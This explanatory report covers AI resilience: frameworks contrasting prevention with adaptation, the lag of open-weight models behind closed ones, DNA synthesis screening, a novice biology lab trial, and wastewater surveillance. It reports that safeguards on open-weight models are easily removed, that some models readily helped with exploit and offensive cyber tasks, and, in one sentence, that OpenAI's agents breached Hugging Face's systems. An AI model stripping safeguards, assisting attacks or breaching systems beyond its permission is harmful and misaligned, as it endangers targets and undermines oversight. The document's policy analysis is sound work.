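# AI resilience: detecting and responding to AI-enabled harm as a complement to preventing misuse

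## What AI resilience means and where the idea came from

AI resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm that artificial intelligence makes possible, easier to cause or larger. The harm may be deliberate, as when a criminal uses a language model to write fraudulent emails, or accidental, as when an institution relies on an AI system that makes bad decisions. People who work on resilience assume that some of this harm will happen whatever developers and governments do to prevent it. They therefore work mostly on things outside the AI model, such as disease surveillance, vaccine production, software repair, backup power and accident reporting.

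Resilience is usually contrasted with prevention, which means stopping misuse before it happens, chiefly by limiting which AI capabilities exist, who can use them and what those people can obtain. A company practises prevention when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or filters users' requests and the model's outputs. Protections like these, built into or around a model, are called safeguards.

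*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for supplementing prevention. It began with the falling cost of training models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, so anyone hoping to supervise every developer of a given capability had a growing number to track. Some developers also leave out safeguards, and a small team can cheaply remove them from an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate uses. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a vaccine researcher. The paper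 concluded that society needs measures that complement prevention rather than replace it.

### The causal chain

They call the complement adaptation, which they define narrowly as reducing the expected damage from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. By this definition, society adapts when banks learn to spot AI-enabled fraud, but not when a company reduces the damage by withdrawing a model that fraudsters were using.

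To find the places where somebody could step in, Bernardi and colleagues laid out a chain of five links:

- **Development:** someone builds an AI system with a certain capability.
- **Diffusion:** the system becomes available to various users.
- **Use:** someone operates it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident.
- **Initial harm:** a first harmful event follows. In a case of misuse, this is the point at which the first step of the attacker's plan succeeds.
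- **Impact:** further damage follows from that event, which one might count in lives, money or national security.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to win a particular person's trust. A developer trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal prose, and the model reaches the public. A cybercriminal uses it to mass-produce messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one employee falls for a message and the criminal gains access to the company's confidential files. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or works out how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

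Prevention acts on development and diffusion. The developer could make the model more likely to refuse such requests, harder to trick into ignoring its training, or easier to identify as the author of a text. It could also release the model in stages, or offer it only through an interface the developer controls and cut off customers who break the rules.

Once the capability is available, three kinds of adaptation remain, one for each later link. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. The arms manufacturer could keep its staff's names and contact details private, so that the criminal has nobody to write to. Punishment also counts as avoidance, because the prospect of a penalty deters people who are deciding whether to commit a crime.

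*Defence* aims to make the messages fail once they have been sent. The company could train its staff to recognise phishing, install tools that flag suspect mail, and restrict its most sensitive files to a handful of people who need a colleague's approval to open them. *Remedy* aims to limit the harm after the theft. Bernardi and colleagues suggested planting false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever ends up with the files. They also suggested that governments make it less attractive for people with hands-on knowledge of the weapon to work for the buyer, since documents are often of limited use without such people.

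One can write the three as factors in a product:

*expected damage = number of harmful uses × chance that a use succeeds × average damage per success*

Avoidance reduces the number of harmful uses, defence reduces the chance that each one succeeds, and remedy reduces the damage from each success. In a hypothetical case, a thousand phishing attempts, of which 2% succeed at a cost of £100,000 each, do £2 million of damage. Halving all three factors cuts the damage to an eighth, or £250,000. Much of the appeal of intervening at several stages is that no single measure has to be very effective. The calculation is optimistic, however, because it treats the factors as independent. A criminal who can't reach half his targets may choose among the rest more carefully.

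The labels depend on how one divides the causal chain. As the 2024 paper acknowledges, any real case has a huge number of causal steps, and several ways of sorting them into five links are equally valid. Bernardi divided the chain differently in a later essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. There the phishing is an ordinary financial scam and the initial harm is the theft of login details. Avoidance means passing laws against the scam and visibly enforcing them, defence means better spam filters and a warier public, and remedy means insurance or compensation for the victims. The 2024 paper recommends choosing one event of interest first and identifying the other links from there.

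Bernardi and colleagues then applied the scheme to election manipulation, terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control in which institutions hand over more decisions to AI because each handover looks efficient. The remedies range from drastic to routine. Governments could rerun a manipulated election, for which the paper cites reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as precedents, or they could provide backup power for hospitals and run drills for restarting an electricity grid. Bernardi and colleagues did not claim that any of these measures works. They offered them as an aid to brainstorming, so the scheme should be judged as a way to find candidate measures, not to decide which are worth the money.

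### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting to threats as each one arises. They describe this work as a cycle of three steps.

In the first step, people identify and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens. They can get information before a system exists, for instance from a register of large training runs, and later from pre-release tests, usage statistics and incident reports. Early information is the most useful because it leaves time to act. The paper gives the example of two American research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-H for health, which invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

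The second step is choosing a response, which means working out how to block a given path to harm, what that would cost, and how much beneficial activity would be lost. A suitable response may not exist yet. Airbags, for example, had to be invented before anyone could choose them as a response to car crashes.

In the third step, institutions implement the response, measure whether it works, and then scale it up, change it or drop it. Bernardi and colleagues expected much of the trouble at this step. Effective measures against smoking, for example, came decades after its dangers were widely understood. Knowledge may stay with a few specialists, the responsible bodies may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. With AI, new problems may also arrive faster than a society can complete the cycle, and some of the damage may be permanent.

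A country with a stockpile of smallpox vaccine has adapted to smallpox. Under this definition, it is resilient only if it would also notice that AI had made another pathogen easier to produce, choose a response, and put it in place in time. Even a long list of protective measures does not show whether a country could do that.

### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

A second scheme, which has since become the more official one, appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Its section on societal resilience sorts measures by what they do about a shock. *Resisting* means lowering the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs, *absorbing* means keeping critical functions running during it, *recovering* means restoring normal function afterwards, and *adapting* means changing the system so that it is less vulnerable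 to the next shock.

For biological attacks, the Safety Report gives examples of each function. Resistance includes checking who is ordering synthetic DNA and screening orders for dangerous sequences before the supplier produces them. Absorption covers contact tracing, quarantine and networks for detecting biological agents early. Recovery relies on stockpiles of medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests). Adaptation means stronger international rules on biosecurity. These examples come from experience with threats that did not involve AI, and the Safety Report says there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against threats that do. It also warns that the four functions overlap. For example, an early-warning network helps a health system keep functioning and allows recovery to begin sooner.

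The two schemes use some of the same terms differently. In the 2024 paper, "adaptation" covers everything downstream of diffusion, while in the Safety Report it is one of four categories. Bernardi and colleagues classify a measure by its distance from the AI system, meaning whether it changes the capability and its spread or the world around them. The Safety Report classifies it by its timing relative to the shock. The table sorts five measures under both schemes. The 2024 paper contains no worked biological example, so the middle column applies its definitions to cases it did not discuss.

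| Measure | Place in the chain of Bernardi and colleagues | Function in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of a model before release | Diffusion, if a bad result can stop the release; otherwise a source of information for the cycle's first step | Resist |
| Screening of DNA orders | Avoidance | Resist |
| Early detection of an outbreak | Defence or remedy, depending on which event counts as the initial harm | Absorb |
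| Stockpiled vaccines | Usually remedy | Recover |
| Stronger international biosecurity rules | No single link; they may support avoidance or the capacity to run the cycle | Adapt |

The 2024 scheme and the Safety Report differ most clearly on audits. Under the 2024 scheme, an audit that can hold back a release counts as prevention because it changes what reaches users, whereas the Safety Report classifies it as a resilience measure.

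DNA screening is harder to classify. Neither scheme treats it as prevention. Bernardi and colleagues count denying someone a resource that a harmful act requires as avoidance, a form of adaptation, while the Safety Report classes screening as resistance. Yet refusing an order may stop an attack from starting, which most people would call prevention. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, makes societal resilience a separate pillar because "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient", but it also places the screening of DNA orders under that pillar (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

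Where DNA screening is classified affects any comparison between prevention and resilience. If screening counts as resilience, then resilience is credited with preventing attacks. If resilience includes only what happens after an attack, it leaves out measures like clean indoor air, which work from the first hour of an outbreak because they were installed years earlier. It is more useful to distinguish stopping misuse from reducing the damage done by capabilities already in circulation. Under that distinction, DNA screening is prevention, while outbreak monitoring, air filtration and vaccine stockpiles are resilience. The term "resist" covers reducing both the severity and the likelihood of a shock. Reducing severity remains part of resilience, but much of the work of reducing likelihood becomes prevention.

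### Where the idea came from

Social scientists used the term "resilience" long before it was applied to AI, and they also disagreed about what it meant. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready a society is for advanced AI, draws on that older work and distinguishes three capacities. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond to a disruption and recover. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for future challenges and adjust to them. Transformative capacity is the ability to put the whole system on a better path, by changing its institutions if necessary. These capacities can conflict. For example, a hospital that recovers from a cyberattack by restoring its computers exactly as they were has coped well but is still vulnerable to the same attack.

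The 2024 paper modelled its approach directly on climate policy, which distinguishes mitigation from adaptation. Mitigation cuts emissions, while adaptation deals with the climate change that happens anyway, for instance by building flood defences or planting different crops. Bernardi and colleagues matched prevention to mitigation, and they cited an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison is a good argument that a serious policy can include both, but it may understate how hard the work will be. Bernardi and colleagues noted that the pathways from emissions to warming, or from smoking to disease, are fairly simple and well understood, whereas AI's part in a given harm is often indirect and diffuse.

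Bernardi's essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. Bernardi credits speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving, along with crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags. But the last three are changes to the car. If the car stands for the AI system, crumple zones look a lot like safeguards, and the history of road safety supports prevention about as well as it supports adaptation.

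A different line of thought came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In late 2023 he published an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, the "d" can stand for defence, democracy, decentralisation or differential technological development. Differential technological development means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Buterin wanted to speed up the ones that protect people, and biosecurity was among his leading examples.

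His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring stopped two earlier outbreaks. This virus spreads further, but air filters in most buildings have cut its transmission, pocket devices detect it from a single breath, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60% of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home, which is enough to bring the number of new infections per case below one, and the pandemic is over within two months. The response doesn't depend on knowing whether anyone caused the pandemic, or who.

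Unlike the other authors, Buterin distrusts central authority. He wants protection that doesn't depend on good people being in charge, and he argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Many of Bernardi and colleagues' recommendations rely on governments, but they did take up Buterin's main point, citing his first essay when they urged governments to encourage AI companies to build defensive tools. Buterin granted that his critics in AI safety had a strong argument that, if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up defence may not be enough without also slowing the dangerous work.

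OpenAI brought the term to a wider public, though it had used similar language for some time. In 2024 it set up a small Societal Resilience Fund with Microsoft. In March 2026, Taylor (2026) confirmed in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that AI resilience was a main programme of the company's non-profit arm, and named the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as its head. The programme is part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers curing diseases. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that it was critical to shift thinking about safety to include a "resilience-style approach". He added that no company could deal with the new threats on its own.

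The Foundation's version of the idea is the widest. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba calls resilience an "ecosystem approach" to mitigating the risks of AI and compares it to the hydrants, building codes and fire brigades that made it safe to light fires in cities. His programme covers biological and cyber threats, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves, including whether they are truthful and stay under human control. Model safety belongs to the first link of the 2024 chain, which adaptation was supposed to complement. Readers who see funding or a policy described as AI resilience therefore have to check which meaning is intended.

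Altman has since stated the idea behind "resilience" more bluntly. In October 2026, he argued that the world must accept some bad uses of AI, though not catastrophic risks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*.

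## What preventing misuse achieves and how long it holds

The amount of harm a society has to absorb depends on how much misuse it can prevent, and for how long. Prevention has four main layers. Three protect the AI model itself: safeguards, restricted release and security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). The fourth, screening DNA orders, controls a material that a biological attacker may need. Security engineers call the use of several independent layers defence in depth, because the failure of one should not be decisive. The three layers around the model are less independent than they look, because someone who obtains the weights can get past all of them at once.

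### Controls on the model

Safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. It can also repair a safeguard once somebody finds a way round it, or withdraw the model altogether. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses all of these options except trained refusal. Trained refusal barely slowed AISI's testers on the recent open-weight models they tried.

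Refusals also vary by task and by model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, which defenders also do. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from Moonshot AI, helped with offensive cyber work without resistance in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

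Developers can keep these safeguards in force by restricting release, either offering the model only through their own interface or limiting it to selected customers such as vetted defenders. Anyone else who wants the capability has to build it, steal it or wait until it is more widely available.

These safeguards last only while the weights stay secret, because a company can't recall weights that others have copied. Bernardi and colleagues point to Meta's Llama model, which appeared online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Someone with access leaked it, so good defences against hackers might not have prevented the leak.

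### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA online from suppliers, who build the sequence and ship it. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how companies like his screen these orders. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

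Suppliers have mostly screened orders by choice. Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. Gammack therefore wants Congress to make it compulsory. He has an interest in this, since a binding rule would remove the advantage of competitors that don't screen. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons the policy has gained momentum, but she also lists the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

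The US government made some screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays coverage in *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identity and screen their orders. The rules phase in over 340 days, so they won't apply in full until October 2027.

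The screening obligation depends on who funds the research. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls on Congress to cover the remaining buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do so by having the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Until such a law passes, screening privately funded orders is voluntary for suppliers, and it is unclear what share of all orders they check. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the new policy for federal grantees will push suppliers to screen every customer. That seems plausible, since a company that has built a screening system for some customers can extend it to the rest fairly cheaply.

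Wang also reports several objections from biosecurity specialists. Esvelt noted that suppliers need only check sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA length), which leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy covers newly sold benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back but don't have to. The policy also applies only within the United States, and people can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA. Hopkins is more hopeful about its international reach, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may have to adopt American standards. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

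Even universal screening could miss dangerous sequences, because a comparison with known pathogens finds only what resembles them. Gammack warns that AI may help people design sequences that look unfamiliar but keep a dangerous function. From 13 October 2026, an American screening standard was due to require suppliers to identify dangerous sequences by their function rather than their resemblance to known pathogens, which is much harder than searching a database. Eleven days before the deadline, Ashwin Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to judge function had not appeared.

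DNA screening has gaps, but unlike controls on models, it still offers protection after a new open-weight model is released. People can get advice from a downloaded model, but they can't get the DNA from it.

### Why controls on models weaken

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that how much this matters depends on what a government is trying to control. A government that wants to know who is building the world's most advanced AI has a "frontier target", and it can watch the few organisations that own the largest computing clusters. Stopping novices from getting help to engineer smallpox is a "fixed-capability target". The first model that can give that help may be extremely expensive to build, but more and more people will be able to afford to build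 one as capable.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first track a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year or less, according to its summary in *Open-weight models*. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

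Bernardi and colleagues cite the French company Mistral as a developer that released some model weights without safeguards, so that users could "test and refine moderation". Rules that bind only some developers have limited effect, because an attacker needs just one capable model. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but not open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

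A government could restrict open weights altogether, but that would also take a useful tool away from defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in 2026. Organisations can also run open-weight models without sending their data to anyone else, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers the defensive benefit overstated. He told The Next Web that, unlike a ransomware crew, a hospital can't change its tactics within a week.

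### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted leading model and its wide availability. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and bases her alternative to long-term restriction on it.

She agrees with her opponents that AI is advancing quickly in coding and science, that sufficiently advanced systems could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt such attacks, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. She disagrees that the only answer is to indefinitely keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a position she attributes to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. She thinks controls on any given capability will eventually fail, but that the leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do. She thinks governments and companies should use that warning to protect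 the likely targets. Her examples include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, monitoring for disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She describes these as a sketch by a non-specialist.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for a time, or researchers can forecast it more clearly so that preparation starts earlier. She therefore finds prevention useful, provided people treat it as a delay. When she presses supporters of "nonproliferation", many turn out to want much the same, so they disagree with her less in practice than in public. She still disagrees with those who would accept very intrusive controls because they doubt that any defence will be ready in time.

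Her argument has limits, and she states most of them. The buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats may arrive at once. She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control, since societies have long experience adapting to people misusing tools but none adapting to machines more capable than people.

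Researchers usually estimate the window by measuring how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. AISI's July estimate for cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. The lower end came from 70 short exercises, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. The upper end came from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI's comparisons for the same model imply a lag of about four months on cyber tasks and six overall.

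In October 2026, Epoch AI gave the newest and a slightly longer estimate of the cyber lag, six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the window is widening. Epoch's general figure was about three months in October 2025, so on that measure the lag grew slightly while AISI saw the cyber lag shrink.

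These figures depend heavily on method. On Epoch's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, just above the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. That comparison suggests a lag of eight months rather than four, though both scores have wide margins of error. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to tests they have seen.

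A lag in test scores is also only a proxy for the window defenders have to prepare. A leak would end that window at once, and if a developer kept a new capability to itself, part of the window would pass before anyone else could prepare. Past lags may not hold for sudden advances either. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. None of these studies measures a window for biological weapons.

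### What fits inside the window

Suppose that the window is between four and seven months. The latest time at which a society can start a protective measure and still finish before the capability spreads is then

*latest start = length of the window − lead time of the measure*

counted from the day the capability first appears. A negative result means that work has to begin before anyone has seen the capability. The table works this out for five measures. The lead times for patches, masks and ventilation are round figures chosen for illustration. The one for DNA screening is the phase-in of the American policy, and the one for vaccines is an international target of 100 days.

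| Measure | Lead time | Latest start, 4-month window | Latest start, 7-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, on devices that update automatically | 1 month | 3 months after the capability appears | 6 months after |
| New stockpile of masks | 9 months | 5 months before | 2 months before |
| Screening rule for federally funded DNA orders | 11 months | 7 months before | 4 months before |
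| New ventilation in public buildings | 3 years | 32 months before | 29 months before |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | 100 days from identification of the pathogen | Can't start until the pathogen is known | Can't start until the pathogen is known |

Only the patch fits comfortably in the time available, and it would not if the lead time included updating hospital equipment or industrial machinery that owners rarely update. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security patches into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The time users take to install a patch therefore matters at least as much as the time it takes to write one.

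The four-month window opens when a model shows the capability, but the 100 days for developing a vaccine begin when someone identifies the pathogen. In a deliberate attack, that would probably happen after the window had closed. During the window, a government can build factories, arrange clinical trials in advance and work on vaccines for likely families of virus, but it can't make the vaccine itself without knowing the target.

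The length of the window hardly matters for ventilation. Even doubling the longer estimate to 14 months would leave a three-year building programme far from complete, so starting one has to be justified by more general benefits, such as protection against ordinary respiratory disease. Holding back a capability makes the most difference for measures of intermediate length. Under these assumptions, a delay of two months beyond a seven-month window would be enough to finish the mask stockpile.

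Forecasting can provide more preparation time than delay can. A warning one year before the capability appeared would extend a four-month window to 16 months, enough for both the masks and the DNA rule. But governments would have to spend money on a prediction that might prove wrong. Preventive measures also take time to put in place. The DNA rule's 340-day phase-in is longer than any of the lags that Epoch, AISI and CAISI reported for 2026.

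### How far AI already helps with biology

Toner thought the buffer had already begun for biological misuse by novices. She cited OpenAI's judgment, in its safety documentation for Deep Research, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Test results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also supported this view, with the best models outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting experiments.

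*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out experiments in a physical laboratory, rather than just answer questions about them. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much help the models could give rather than how much ordinary customers would get.

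The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. With so few successes, the difference is far too small to support a conclusion. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That result fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The language-model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

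Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that access to a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of a moderate hindrance. People with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the language-model users' opinion of the models fell during the trial. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, errors that novices would have had difficulty noticing.

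The trial provides some evidence against a very large effect but little evidence about a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model.

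Real misuse would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It might be easier in other ways, because a real attacker could have more than eight weeks, some scientific training, or more skill with language models than a four-hour course provides. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

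The trial also predates the current models. GPT-5, the most advanced OpenAI model it tested, became available to participants only two weeks before the trial ended. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 now scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, which suggests that anyone can download a model roughly as capable as the ones the participants used. Benchmark scores can't show whether the closed models of 2026 would help a novice in the laboratory more than the trial's models.

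## Detecting an outbreak early

Most of the response to an epidemic, from handing out masks to developing a vaccine, has to wait until someone notices the outbreak. Biosurveillance is the routine gathering and analysis of information about disease to detect outbreaks early. It works much the same way whether the outbreak came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker who had help from an AI model. A country can therefore justify part of the cost by what it learns about ordinary infections.

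### From infection to public alarm

The familiar way to detect an outbreak is through clinics. A sick person sees a doctor, who orders a test, and a laboratory reports the result. This works well for diseases that quickly make people seriously ill, but it misses people who have no symptoms, can't get to a doctor or never take a test. It also tends to find only what the doctor suspects. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* reports that most standard diagnostic tests look for specific pathogens, though doctors have recently begun to use broader sequencing in some cases, such as travellers who return to the UK with a fever.

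Wastewater monitoring can detect a pathogen even if nobody infected has seen a doctor, because infected people shed its genetic material into the sewers. One sample from a treatment plant covers everyone connected to it. Scientists identified poliovirus in sewage as early as 1939. Other programmes sample aircraft toilets, because long-distance travellers can quickly carry a new disease around the world. Some collect nasal swabs from the public and test them in batches. Lungfish (2026), a monitoring project with more than twenty wastewater sites, also samples air.

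At a sewage works, staff often combine small amounts of sewage taken over 24 hours into one sample, so that the result doesn't depend on who used the toilet in one hour. In the laboratory, technicians concentrate the viruses, extract the genetic material and prepare it for a sequencing machine. The machine produces reads, which are short strings of genetic code from fragments in the sample. Software compares the reads with known genomes and picks out the few that an analyst needs to examine.

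An unexpected result then needs confirmation. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample and checking it by a second method. Finally, health officials decide whether to warn hospitals, order wider testing, tell the public or take steps to slow the spread, and infections keep growing throughout this process.

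### Searching for known and unknown pathogens

Most wastewater programmes use PCR, a technique that copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It is cheap, fast and sensitive. The diagnostics company bioMérieux claims that its new wastewater test detects more than 40 pathogens in about an hour (Wastewater Digest, *bioMérieux launches multiplex PCR test for wastewater pathogen monitoring*). But the targets have to be chosen in advance, so PCR can't find a virus that nobody has described, and it may miss a known one if the chosen stretch has changed.

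Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so no one has to decide in advance which organism to look for. It can therefore reveal a new virus, or a familiar virus carrying a gene that doesn't belong to it. But nearly all the reads are irrelevant. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains that most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and that most of the viruses in it infect bacteria rather than people. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues analysed four sets of wastewater data in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* and found that viruses that infect humans typically supplied between 2.5 and 18 of every million reads.

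Hybrid capture is a compromise between the two. Technicians add probes, short pieces of genetic material that stick to matching fragments, and sequence mainly what the probes pull out. A set of probes can cover thousands of viruses, far more than a PCR test. It can also catch close relatives of those viruses, but it may miss something entirely unfamiliar.

The methods work best together. In *Testing wastewater for public health*, the European Commission's research centre proposes untargeted sequencing to discover unexpected pathogens and targeted sequencing to follow the most important known ones. SecureBio (2026), which runs one of the main sequencing programmes, considers PCR unmatched for quickly expanding the search once the pathogen is known. It is trying to shorten the time between identifying a new threat and having a validated PCR test for it.

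### How many people catch the disease before the alarm

A short calculation shows how much sequencing early detection requires. Suppose a laboratory sequences *N* reads a week. Let *A* be the fraction of reads that come from the pathogen in a week when 1% of people catch it. Twice as many infections should produce about twice as much viral material, so if a share *w* of the population catches the disease in some week, that week yields

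*pathogen reads = N × A × w / 0.01*

Adding up all the weeks since the outbreak began replaces *w* with *c*, the share of people who have caught the disease so far. If an analyst needs *K* pathogen reads before raising the alarm, the alarm comes when *N × A × c / 0.01* reaches *K*. Rearranging gives

*c = 0.01 × K / (N × A)*

If a laboratory sequences ten billion reads a week and *A* is one in ten million, it would see 1,000 reads from the pathogen in a week when 1% of people caught the disease. An alarm set at 100 reads would therefore go off when 0.1% of people have caught it, which is 1,000 people in a city of one million.

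The outbreak keeps growing while the sample containing those 100 reads is shipped, sequenced and analyzed. If infections double every 3.5 days, then after a one-week lag the share of people infected rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, or 4,000 people in the same city. After two weeks it reaches 1.6%, or 16,000 people.

Doubling the amount of sequencing halves the threshold, but at this growth rate it brings the alarm forward by only 3.5 days. Cutting 3.5 days from the laboratory's turnaround has the same effect. At its fastest, CASPER, the American wastewater network to which SecureBio belongs, has reported a result within seven days. In March 2026, it told a local public health partner about measles in a sample collected a week earlier. SecureBio sees a way to reach five days and, with heavy investment, three. Going from seven days to three would bring the alarm forward as much as sequencing 2.2 times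 as many reads.

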